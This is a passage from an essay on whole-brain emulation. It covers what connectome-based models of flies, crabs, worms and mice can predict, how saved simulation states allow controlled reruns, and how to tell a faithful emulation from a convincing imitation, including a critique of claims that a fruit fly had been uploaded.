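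Measuring which direction T4c prefers would have been enough to rule out the reversed versions. Those versions had also swapped the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that feed into T4c. Once the modellers kept only the versions in which T4c preferred upward movement, the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9 were correct too.

The team also tested how much the wiring alone could predict. With random values for the unknown properties, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark quite well, but it predicted the direction of movement poorly. The results were about as poor when the team treated all excitatory types as one type and all inhibitory types as another. Some of what a neuron does therefore follows from its connections, and some depends on properties that differ between cell types and that the scan did not show.

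This work supports Byrnes at least as much as Hayworth. The modellers could train the network only because scientists already knew what the circuit was for, and nobody could write a training task like this for most of the human brain. It may be possible to infer a circuit's purpose from its wiring. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses connections alone to predict that six cell types in the fly help it see shapes. If experiments confirm this prediction, the training approach would be more useful.

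### Different parameters, same rhythm

The backward-working fly models are an example of an older problem. In crabs and related animals, a small circuit produces a steady rhythm that moves part of the stomach. Three kinds of neuron (PD, LP and PY) fire in turn. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the synaptic strengths and the properties of the neurons. Widely different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms.

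An invented example shows how two circuits can produce the same rhythm but respond differently to the same change. Suppose that neuron PD inhibits neuron LP, and that LP starts to fire 50s + r milliseconds after PD stops, where s is the strength of the synapse and r is the time LP needs to recover by itself. One crab has s = 2 and r = 100, and another has s = 3 and r = 50. LP fires after 200 milliseconds in both, so recording the rhythm can't distinguish them. If an experimenter blocks the synapse, s becomes 0, and LP fires after 100 milliseconds in the first crab but after 50 in the second.

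A copy of the first crab that used the second crab's values would therefore respond wrongly to a drug that weakens the synapse. In this example, the modeller could find the right values by combining a scan with a recording, but not from either alone. If the size of the synapse in the scan showed that s was 2, the modeller could use the recorded rhythm to calculate that r was 100.

Real circuits have many more unknowns, and a scan doesn't show all of them equally well. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder altered 100 versions of the crab model that had different parameters but similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own ion channels. Electron microscopy shows the synapses but not the channels, so if other circuits are similar, it misses the values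 that matter most.

### How many neurons researchers would have to record

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar develop a theory of how much recording of neural activity a wiring map can replace. They use an artificial "teacher" network to stand for the brain. They give a "student" network the same connections but different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses, then train it to reproduce what the teacher does.

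When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with internal activity that differed from the teacher's, like the fly models that worked backwards. But when they also trained it to match recordings from a small share of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons matched the teacher's too. The number of neurons they needed to record depended mainly on how many independent patterns of activity the network produced, not on how many neurons it had.

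For example, suppose the activity of 10,000 neurons is always some mixture of 20 patterns. Recording a few dozen well-chosen neurons may show how much of each pattern is present at any moment. The known wiring then limits what the other neurons can be doing. Without the wiring, a modeller could match the recorded neurons perfectly and still be wrong about all the others.

This is the best theoretical reason to think that pessimists overstate how much of a living brain researchers must measure. Surgeons have already recorded from a few hundred neurons at once in patients. If a region of the human brain produced only a hundred or so independent patterns of activity, recordings on that scale might determine most of its unknown values.

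The student-teacher result has two large limitations. First, the student and the teacher obey equations of the same form, so the student has no missing mechanisms. But the worm experiment found signals that did not travel along the wiring, and recording more neurons would not correct a model that leaves them out. Second, a patient lying in bed for a week produces only some of the activity patterns that their brain can produce. The recordings would not reveal values that had no effect on the recorded activity, and those values might matter later when the person falls in love or learns to drive.

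### Testing mouse models with changes they have never seen

If several models fit the same recordings, researchers can try to tell them apart by disturbing the brain and checking which model predicts the result. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, by Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues in eLife, shows how much this can change the ranking. It compared two kinds of network. The first was a generic network that neuroscientists often fit to recordings, in which any neuron can excite or inhibit any other. In the second, which included some biology, neurons produced spikes, each was either excitatory or inhibitory, and the inhibitory ones connected only to neurons in their own area of the brain.

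The team began with two artificial circuits whose structure they knew. Each had 500 neurons, split evenly between areas A and B. Signals went only from A to B in one circuit and both ways in the other, but the two circuits behaved almost identically when left alone. The models had to learn from recordings of this undisturbed activity and then predict how A would respond when the team activated or silenced B. The biological networks' predictions of the change in how often A became active were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 48.5 for the generic networks.

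The second test used recordings from 18 mice that had learned to lick a spout after feeling a touch on a whisker. The modellers fitted networks of 1,500 neurons to activity from six areas of the cortex. Other experiments had briefly silenced each area to see how this affected licking, and the modellers did not use those results in training. The biological networks' predictions of the change in licking were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the generic networks.

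In both tests, the generic networks had fitted undisturbed activity better, so choosing a model by its fit to ordinary recordings would have meant choosing the wrong one. Most of the other models' advantage came from two anatomical facts: a neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory, and inhibition stays local. Adding spikes made little difference, perhaps because the experimenters had silenced whole areas rather than single cells.

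The improvement in real mice was modest, and an average error of 16 points is still large. The team had no wiring map of these animals. They took neurons from 18 mice and set the connections between them through training, so this was not a test of a connectome. The result does show that a little correct information about structure can help a model predict what happens in new conditions.

For mice, the best match between wiring and activity comes from the cubic millimetre of visual cortex described earlier. The MICrONS project recorded from about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched films, then scanned the same tissue. In 2025, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used these data to show that neurons with similar visual responses are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their branches come. In a companion study, Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from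 several mice. After a short recording from a new mouse, the network could predict how that animal's neurons would respond to unfamiliar kinds of image. It could also help to predict a neuron's anatomical type from its activity.

Wang's network is useful for deciding which experiments to do, but its internal connections are not the mouse's, so it is a simulation. It needed much less data from the new mouse than it would have needed starting from nothing, which supports the idea that brains of the same species have a lot in common. This doesn't show that anyone could have made the predictions from the new mouse's wiring.

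Other modellers have started from the wiring. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* describes networks whose starting connections reflect those of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the MICrONS tissue. These networks outperformed unconstrained ones on simple decisions. That suggests the cortex's wiring is good for computing, but a network can make good decisions without resembling the mouse its connections came from.

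### Which values a scan can supply

None of these projects failed because its computer was too slow. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system, and that large clusters have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, but they describe the models as "severely data-constrained". Computer memory and the links between processors are still a problem for simulating mammal brains, but a larger machine would only run the same guesses about synapses and ion channels on a larger scale.

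The studies give a reasonable idea of which guesses a scan can replace.

| What a model needs | What a scan of dead tissue offers | What has to come from living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Direct evidence, apart from tracing errors | Nothing |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | A good guess from cell type or molecular labels | Tests of exceptions, such as neurons that send both kinds of signal |
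| Relative strength of connections between the same two cell types | An estimate from the number and size of synapses | Recordings from connected pairs, to check the estimate |
| Absolute strength of a synapse | Little, without a rule learned elsewhere | Recordings for each pair of cell types |
| Excitability, response speed and spontaneous firing | Little from electron microscopy, perhaps more from molecular labels | Recordings from each cell type, and possibly from the individual |
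| Signals that bypass synapses | Labels showing which cells make a chemical and which can detect it | Stimulation experiments that measure the effect |
| How connections change with experience | The results of past learning | Experiments that last as long as the learning does |

Most entries in the last column describe rules about cell types, and researchers can learn these rules from other brains. Shiu and colleagues took their constants from other flies and still predicted fairly well which neurons would make a fly feed. Nothing in the modelling work suggests that emulating a human brain in general would require stimulating every neuron in a person's brain.

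There is much less evidence about copying one particular person. The worm atlas pools data from 113 animals, the mouse networks pool data from 18, and the fly model predicts the behaviour of flies that nobody scanned. None of these studies tested whether a model matched one animal better than another. The crab results give some reason to worry, because individual crabs produce the same rhythm with different ion channels. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests recording a modest number of the person's neurons during life and using the recordings to choose among the models that fit the scan. This would be less drastic than experimenting on the person's tissue. Nobody knows whether these recordings would be enough, or whether molecular labels in a preserved brain would make them unnecessary.

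Researchers could test this by recording from ten larval zebrafish, scanning all ten, and building a model of each from its own scan and functional values measured in the other nine. If each model predicted its own fish better than it predicted the others, values from other fish would be enough to preserve at least some individual differences. If not, researchers could add recordings from the modeled fish, a few neurons at a time, to find out how many were needed. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent zebrafish projects at about $100 per reconstructed neuron. At that rate, the ten wiring maps would cost around $100 million.

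## What can be learned from a simulation that is saved, reset and rerun

The operators of a simulation can save a copy of its complete state, called a checkpoint, and restart the simulation from it as often as they like. Each run from a checkpoint is called a branch. Repeated tests on the model can therefore start from the same state, which pessimists complain is impossible with a living brain. Checkpoints don't remove that problem for tests on the brain the model is supposed to match.

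### What a checkpoint has to contain

A checkpoint must include everything that affects what happens next. The fly brain model that Shiu's team built is a simple case. It has two changing numbers for each of its roughly 127,400 neurons, the voltage and the fading input, which take up about two megabytes at eight bytes per number. But a spike in this model takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron. If the operators saved only the voltages and inputs, every spike in transit would be lost at the restart. The checkpoint must therefore also list those spikes and when each is due to arrive.

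More realistic models have more to save. A synapse that learns has a strength and often a record of recent activity that determines how the strength will change. If a model includes the slow molecular processes from Byrnes's taste-aversion example, the saved state must include how far each process has got, or the simulated animal will lose its memory of a meal it ate four hours earlier. The saved state must also include the body's muscle lengths, limb positions, blood oxygen and perhaps hormone levels, and the position and speed of every object in the environment.

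If the model uses random numbers, for example to decide whether a synapse releases its transmitter, the operators must also save the state of the random-number generator. Computers usually produce these numbers by a fixed rule, so a generator restored to its old state will produce the same sequence.

Operators can easily verify that a checkpoint is complete by running the model for one second, restoring the checkpoint, running it again with no change, and comparing every variable. If anything differs, either the checkpoint is missing something or the computer did its arithmetic in a different order. Large machines divide long sums among many processors and round after each addition, so the order can change the last digit.

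Checkpoints of large brains would be very big. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain modelled as a network of spiking neurons needs 8,000 terabytes of memory. A model with ion channels needs 10,000 terabytes, and one that also tracks neurotransmitters and metabolites needs a million. If memory scales with the number of synapses, a mouse brain needs a thousandth as much. In the spiking-neuron estimate, half the memory holds the list of connections, which a laboratory could store once if the wiring stayed fixed. Saving the other 4,000 terabytes at each checkpoint would take a little over an hour at one terabyte a second.

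In principle, researchers can record every variable in a simulation, but for a human brain this would be impractical. The roadmap assumes that a spiking model takes a thousand steps per simulated second, so a complete recording would fill four million terabytes for each second. Researchers could instead save occasional checkpoints. If something interesting happened, they would go back to the last checkpoint before it and rerun that stretch, recording the neurons they wanted to study.

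### Tests that no living brain allows

Suppose an emulated fly hesitates between two odours and then turns left. Researchers could reset the emulation to half a second before the turn, silence one neuron, and see whether the fly still turns left. They could then reset it again and silence a different neuron. Everything else, including the random numbers, is the same in each run, so any difference must come from the silenced neuron. With real flies, they would have to compare different trials or different animals and average out everything else that varied.

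A single pair of branches shows what the neuron did at one moment. To learn what it usually does, researchers need pairs that start from many checkpoints, with the fly hungry, tired or halfway through cleaning its antennae.

Branches can also run at the same time on different computers. Silencing each neuron in the fly model in turn would take about 127,400 branches, which a laboratory could divide among as many machines as it could afford. Resetting reduces the work each test takes, but testing every pair of neurons would still require about eight billion branches.

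Quick tests weaken one of Byrnes's arguments. He doubts that anyone could repair a failed model they did not understand, and with twenty missing mechanisms there are about a million combinations to try. If each test took a minute, a thousand computers could try them all in under 18 hours. But the researchers would need to have listed all twenty mechanisms, written working code for each, and found a reliable way to score the results. Physiologists took twenty years to explain how oxytocin neurons fire together, and rerunning a simulation would not have put the right mechanism on the list. Byrnes's argument therefore still holds for mechanisms that nobody suspects.

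If the emulated brain is a person's, researchers also have to ask whether deleting a branch harms anyone, which a later section discusses.

### How many runs the pairing saves

Suppose that a neuron in the model fires 100 spikes per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that silencing another neuron lowers the average by 1. Researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If every run is independent, the number they need in each condition is

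n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. The experiment takes about 3,140 runs across its two conditions.

Now suppose that the researchers run the two conditions as a pair of branches from the same checkpoint, with the same random numbers. A branch that would have had an unusually high count without the silencing will probably have a high count with it too. If the correlation between the paired counts is ρ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.99 this is only about 1.4, and the number of pairs becomes

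n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.4² / 1² ≈ 16

That is 32 runs instead of 3,140, although in practice they would need about two more pairs because they have to estimate the standard deviation from a small sample. The saving depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between paired branches | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 785 |
| 0 | 1,570 |

Restoring the random number generator is not always enough to keep the correlation high. If silencing a neuron means that one synapse no longer uses a random number, that number goes to the next synapse, and every later event gets a different number than in the original run. Programmers can avoid this by giving each synapse its own sequence of random numbers, tied to simulation time.

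Chaos is harder to avoid. If brains are chaotic, as Sandberg and Bostrom suspect, even nearly identical branches will drift apart. Suppose the difference between two branches doubles every 50 milliseconds. A disturbance of one part in a million would grow to full size in about a second, because twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. One a thousand times smaller would take only half a second longer. Once the difference reaches full size, the branches are effectively independent, and the researchers again need 1,570 pairs.

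How quickly the two branches diverge depends on what the experimenters measure. The exact times of spikes may stop matching within a second, while the fly still chooses the same odour in both branches a minute later. Sandberg and Bostrom note that noise in real brains does not prevent meaningful states from developing, so measures of behaviour may stay correlated for much longer than measures of single neurons. No one can measure how much longer until an emulation exists.

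Paired branches are therefore best for immediate effects. To find out whether a drug slows an emulated mouse's learning over a month, researchers would probably need to compare averages and spreads across many separate runs. Modellers already do something like this when they check a simulation. Senk (2026) describes a benchmark for a model of a small patch of cortex, in which modellers compare the statistics of the model's activity with reference data before measuring the computer's energy use.

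### Simplifying a detailed model until its behaviour changes

The 2008 roadmap suggests using early emulations to find out how much detail a brain model needs. Researchers would build a "gold standard" model of a piece of brain at the highest resolution they could manage. They would then simplify it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changed, showing which details mattered.

Checkpoints allow a more precise test of which details a simulation needs. Suppose the reference model tracks the concentration of a messenger molecule inside every neuron. Researchers could run it many times from one checkpoint with different random numbers to see how much its behaviour varies by chance. They would then fix the concentration at its average and run this simplified model from the same checkpoint. If its behaviour stayed within that range, they could drop the variable and test the next.

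Each test has to last as long as the process it removes, because a ten-minute test would make the eight-hour process behind taste aversion look useless. One detail can also compensate for the loss of another. If two kinds of ion channel do similar jobs, a neuron might work with either one missing but fail with both missing, so researchers who only remove them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the neuron needs neither.

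The method also takes a lot of computation. By the roadmap's estimates, simulating a human brain in real time takes 10¹⁸ operations a second as a network of spiking neurons, 10²² with ion channels, and 10²⁵ with neurotransmitters and metabolites. The most detailed of these models needs ten million times as much computation as the simplest, so researchers would have to begin with a small animal. If the requirement scales with the number of connections, simulating a male fruit fly at the most detailed level would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly what one of today's largest supercomputers can do. The lack of data is a harder problem, because nobody has measured most of the concentrations that such a model would contain.

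If the method worked, later emulations could need much less computing power than the first. Two workshop participants suspected that early emulations would need to model protein complexes, but even they thought that researchers who understood the basics could run most of a mature emulation as spiking neurons or simple electrical compartments.

Lappalainen's team had already tried this kind of simplification when they merged the fly's visual cell types into two, but they could compare the result with measurements from real flies. Researchers who compare a simplified model only with a more detailed one learn which details affect the detailed model's behavior. If the detailed model has no neuropeptides, simplifying it cannot show them that a fly needs neuropeptides to feed.

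### What neuroscience methods find in a microprocessor

The roadmap also proposes testing reconstruction methods on artificial datasets with a known ground truth, such as the virtual tissue that NETMORPH grows. Methods meant to explain how a circuit functions can be tested the same way, and the best-known such test used a computer chip.

The idea began as a joke, which Brown (2014) retells in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer studying a radio would trace its parts and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, cut one transistor out of each, and report that the buzzing was statistically significant.

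*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a version of this experiment. Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, and written a simulator. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor, break any of them, and start again with an undamaged chip. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

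They began by disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) It would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because transistors perform simple steps in operations such as addition, and one game happened to require a particular step while it was starting up.

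Other standard methods did little better. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to brightness. But none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one place helps to predict later activity in another. With it they correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

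Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns revealed some that closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But someone with only these results would still not know that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next, which is how an engineering student would explain it.

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists will not come to understand the brain through more data alone, and that they should try their methods on systems they already understand. They acknowledge that a processor is very different from a brain. They studied only the first few seconds of each game, and they think breaking transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instruction the chip was carrying out. The study is strong evidence against applying these methods naively,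 but much weaker evidence that a careful programme of experiments would fail.

The study also bears on the dispute about copying a brain without understanding it. The simulator ran the games even though none of these methods could explain how. It worked because its makers had the wiring and knew the rule that every transistor follows, which is what Sandberg and Bostrom hope to have for neurons. But the microscope images did not show 1,018 transistors, 22 per cent of the total, so the makers inferred them from the circuit's layout, using their knowledge of how engineers design chips. Byrnes could fairly reply that even this copy depended on some understanding of the original.

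Matching a brain's overall activity is also not a very demanding test of an emulation, because a games console's chip can do it in some respects. Averaged over small regions, the chip's activity had a frequency spectrum much like a brain's. As with neurons, pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated even though larger groups were not independent.

### Synthetic brains

A chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, so a method that works on chips might still fail on neurons. Artificial brains with more realistic parts would give a better test. The Carboncopies Foundation (2024), a brain-emulation nonprofit whose president is Randal Koene, announced a contest based on such a test, the Brain Emulation Challenge. The foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes the contest as modelled on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that computer-vision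 researchers used to compare their programs in a yearly competition. Neuroscientists have no equivalent, because no one fully understands the circuits and functions of any real brain.

The foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) describes how the contest is supposed to work. An extended version of NETMORPH grows a population of neurons. Another program chooses and adjusts their synapses so that the circuit performs a function that the organisers keep secret. The software then simulates experiments a neuroscientist might do on this tissue, including electron microscopy, electrode recordings and calcium imaging, with realistic noise and errors. Contestants get only the resulting data and build a working model from it. The organisers then compare the model with the original.

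The organisers will mainly judge whether the model performs the hidden function. The foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* adds that contestants will receive a structural score and a list of the changes that would turn their wiring into the correct wiring. For example, if the true circuit connects A to C but the model connects A to B, the list would include deleting the connection from A to B and adding one from A to C. The foundation's *BrainGenix-EVM* also lists planned measures of how well the types of neuron match, whether synapses are in the right places, and how closely each model neuron's firing follows that of its original. Some of these are goals that programmers may not have implemented yet, according to the page.

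One of the practice circuits shows why a single score would not be enough. Its seven neurons produce a spike when one of the two inputs fires but not when both do. Suppose a contestant copies every connection but makes the inhibitory synapses too weak. The wiring score would be perfect, but the circuit would also fire when both inputs did. Another contestant might ignore the wiring and build a different circuit that gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs. That circuit would pass the main test, although it would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The organisers are right to report structure and activity as well, but these measures are secondary in the contest and should count for more when judging an emulation.

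There are no results from contestants yet. In December 2025, the foundation was still preparing to launch the contest. In October 2026, its page *Challenge Level 1* still described the datasets as in preparation, with no download available and question marks in place of many specifications. The foundation has reported tests of the software that makes the artificial data. In a 2025 thesis, Thomas Liao found that a graphics processor could draw colour images of virtual tissue at 942 million pixels a second, about twice as fast as an ordinary processor. This speed helps produce large datasets, but it is not evidence that anyone can reconstruct a brain from them.

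The first level will be much easier than real tissue. It will contain only a few neurons, of two types that are easy to tell apart, with nothing in the space between them. Each neuron will have a cell body and an axon but no dendrites, and any two neurons will share at most one synapse. Later levels will add complications gradually, so that contestants can see which one makes their method fail. This order is sensible because a method that fails at the first level would also fail on a mouse brain.

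Success would be harder to interpret because the virtual tissue contains only the mechanisms its makers put in. Real brains probably contain mechanisms nobody knows about, which is the hardest problem in emulation. The foundation acknowledges that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete, and suggests that contestants imagine the data came from a newly discovered species related to ones they know.

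The organisers could turn this weakness into a test by secretly including a mechanism that the published description left out, such as a chemical signal that bypasses the synapses. They would see how many contestants noticed that something was missing and how many just adjusted their parameters until the model seemed to fit. Sandberg feared that emulation researchers would make the latter mistake, and synthetic brains offer an easy way to find out how common it is.

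### Why only a brain can show that the model is right

Researchers can find out precisely what a model does by resetting and rerunning it, but not whether the brain does the same. If the model is wrong, each rerun will repeat the error.

Recall the two imaginary crabs from the previous section, which had the same delay of 200 milliseconds until an experimenter blocked a synapse. The delay then fell to 100 in the first crab and 50 in the second. A modeller who emulates the first crab with the second crab's values will therefore be wrong by 50 milliseconds about the blocked synapse. In general, if a model's prediction is wrong by b on average and single runs vary with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

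b² + σ²/n

More runs reduce the second term, the random error, but not the first. With a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, 10,000 runs would reduce it to 0.1 milliseconds, but the answer would still be wrong by 50 milliseconds.

Only measurements from the crab can reveal this, but the models can help the modeller choose what to measure. She can build a model with each set of values and look for an experiment for which their predictions differ. Recording the undisturbed rhythm would not distinguish them, because both predict a delay of 200 milliseconds. If the synapse were completely blocked, their predictions would differ by 50 milliseconds. A drug that halved the synapse's strength would reduce the delays by half as much, to 150 and 125 milliseconds. With a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, that difference of 25 is enough to tell the models apart in a few trials.

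Planning of this kind could make experiments on living subjects fewer and gentler. Researchers could try thousands of harsh interventions on rival models, then look for the mildest one that would still distinguish between the models in a real animal or a consenting patient. For someone whose brain will be scanned after death, they would have to use provisional models based on other people's brains to decide what to record while the person was still alive.

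## How to tell a faithful emulation from a convincing imitation

In March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fruit fly. The fly walked around a sandpit looking for pieces of banana, sometimes stopping to clean itself, while dots representing its brain flickered alongside. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim. The news site Futurism repeated it uncritically and quoted Wissner-Gross's description of the fly as "a copy of a biological brain".

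### What Eon connected

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (10 March 2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as dust settling on an antenna, activates particular sensory neurons in Shiu's fly brain model. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and turns it into commands for NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

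The neuron oDN1 sets walking speed, DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, and MN9, the feeding neuron from Shiu's experiments, triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each would affect the body. The leg movements came from controllers trained to imitate real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control those movements, and Eon modelled none of them, as the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out. The video also showed activity from Lappalainen's model of the visual system, but Eon called this "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

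In its technical account, which is much more careful than its announcement, Eon Systems warned against taking the work as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour. Andregg later told The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", and spoke of different levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that, on this view, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. The roadmap's levels are more useful here. The virtual fly falls well short of a species-generic emulation because it has only a few behaviours and hardly any capacity to learn. Nobody has compared it with the fly whose brain supplied the wiring.

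### How a body can hide a bad brain

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects more generally that a virtual body that can already balance, walk and groom may turn noisy or badly timed signals from the brain model into normal-looking steps. Even a random generator might produce something like fly behaviour. A simple environment makes this worse, because there may be only one sensible thing to do at any moment. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that Eon could have replaced the brain model with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and made much the same video.

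Neither critic tried this on Eon's system, but other researchers have made lifelike virtual flies without a fly's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of a network trained on the movements of real flies. Another appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues connected a network based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body. They left the worm network unchanged and trained a second network to turn its activity into forces at the fly's joints, which let the worm network drive the fly's legs. Because worms have no legs, the skill must have come from the training.

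One remedy is to avoid training and check whether the result depends on the real wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated a fly's brain and nerve cord, linked them to the NeuroMechFly body by fixed rules, and had the fly search for 32 sources of odour. It reached 95 per cent of them, but only 18 per cent after they rewired the network so that each neuron kept the number and sign of its connections but had different partners.

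*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt the system and traced the navigation to one of the fixed rules, which slowed the legs on the side with more odour. The original result had looked like strong evidence that the wiring was guiding the fly, but the network only supplied a single number that set how strongly the rule acted. With the rule switched off, the fly reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. With the number fixed at 1, flies with intact, shuffled and damaged networks reached 23.5, 22.9 and 24.8 sources. The shuffled networks in the original experiment probably failed because they produced the wrong number.

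The rebuild missed the standard of accuracy that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. Its intact fly reached 22.8 sources, compared with 30.25 in the original. Both papers are recent preprints. But his experiment with the fixed number is a simple check that anyone who puts a brain model in a body should make.

When two fly connectomes were run without a walking controller, the simulated flies still extended the proboscis to sugar, and their leg muscles resisted a push. But their six legs never coordinated, and the flies tipped over. Such failures are informative, and a trained controller would have hidden them.

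A simulated animal can also behave well when its brain model is faulty. The simulated fly that Minnick and colleagues used reached nearly every odour source, but its untuned network responded so similarly to two test odours that it could barely tell them apart. Each odour activated 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odours in the mushroom body. Largely the same cells responded to both, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of these cells.

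### The same outputs from different rules

The roadmap's formal definitions make it clear where a trained body fits in. As before, small letters stand for the original brain and capitals for the model:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

Sandberg and Bostrom require the difference between the original system's state and the simulation's state, |x(t) − X(t)|, to stay below a set limit. For an emulation, the simulation's internal dynamics, F, must also match the original's, f, so that the outputs do not agree merely because of a convenient choice of G, the function that turns the simulation's state into output. Eon's trained controllers are part of G. A real fly's nerve cord has changing states of its own, so anyone copying the whole nervous system has to include it in f.

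Different rules can produce the same outputs. For example, a neuron might fire on every third pulse it receives, while its model fires every three seconds whatever the input. If a tester sends one pulse a second, the two will always match. She can discover the fault only by changing the input. If she leaves out one pulse, the neuron fires a second late while the model fires on time.

The limit on |x(t) − X(t)|, the difference between the emulation's state and the original's at time t, is too strict for brains, because noise and chaos would soon make even a second run of the original exceed it. The Carboncopies Foundation wants an emulated fly's neurons to fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's. Testers can reasonably require typical patterns to match, but not the exact time of each spike.

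### A standard that the original could pass

A fairer standard is that the copy should resemble the original about as closely as the original resembles itself on another day, and more closely than other individuals do.

To apply this to a person, testers would give the same set of tests on two days and calculate how similar the results were, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). They would then compare the original's results with those of other people and of the copy. The position of a copy with similarity s, between a typical stranger and the original, is

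(s − similarity of other people) / (self-similarity − similarity of other people)

These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Compared with the original | Similarity | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The original on another day | 0.80 | 1 |
| Copy A | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Copy B | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Other people, on average | 0.50 | 0 |

Copy A is nearly as good as the tests can show. Copy B is closer to the original than the average stranger is, but if strangers' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, about one person in 44 is as close. The roadmap's definition of an individual emulation rules out copy B, since it requires the copy to be more like the original than any other brain is. But testers who compared copy B with only ten strangers would have a 79 per cent chance of finding nobody closer, so they need a large comparison group, preferably including siblings.

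A copy that scored 0.95 should make the testers suspicious. The person could not reproduce their own results that closely, so the makers have probably fitted the model to one day's record, including that day's random variation. The expected score also depends on the time between tests. A person retested after a year might score only 0.70 against their earlier results, so it would be unfair to hold a year-old copy to 0.80.

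An average can hide a serious loss. If copy A took twenty tests, it could score 0.80 on nineteen and 0.40 on memory of its own past, and still average 0.78. Testers should therefore apply the standard to each test separately. If each test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, even a perfect copy would fail about one of the twenty, so testers would have to repeat any failed test.

The tests also have to distinguish individuals. Nearly every hungry fly extends its proboscis to sugar, so other flies would score almost as high as the original. A fly model that fails this test is bad, but passing doesn't show which fly's brain it reproduces.

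### Linssen and Koene's tests

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose tests at two levels. Network tests measure how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly their activity correlates and how the network responds to stimuli. The tests at the second level are mostly standard psychological tests. In the N-back task, for example, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter N places earlier. In the Stroop test, they name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Other tests cover planning, dexterity, language, social understanding and personal memories.

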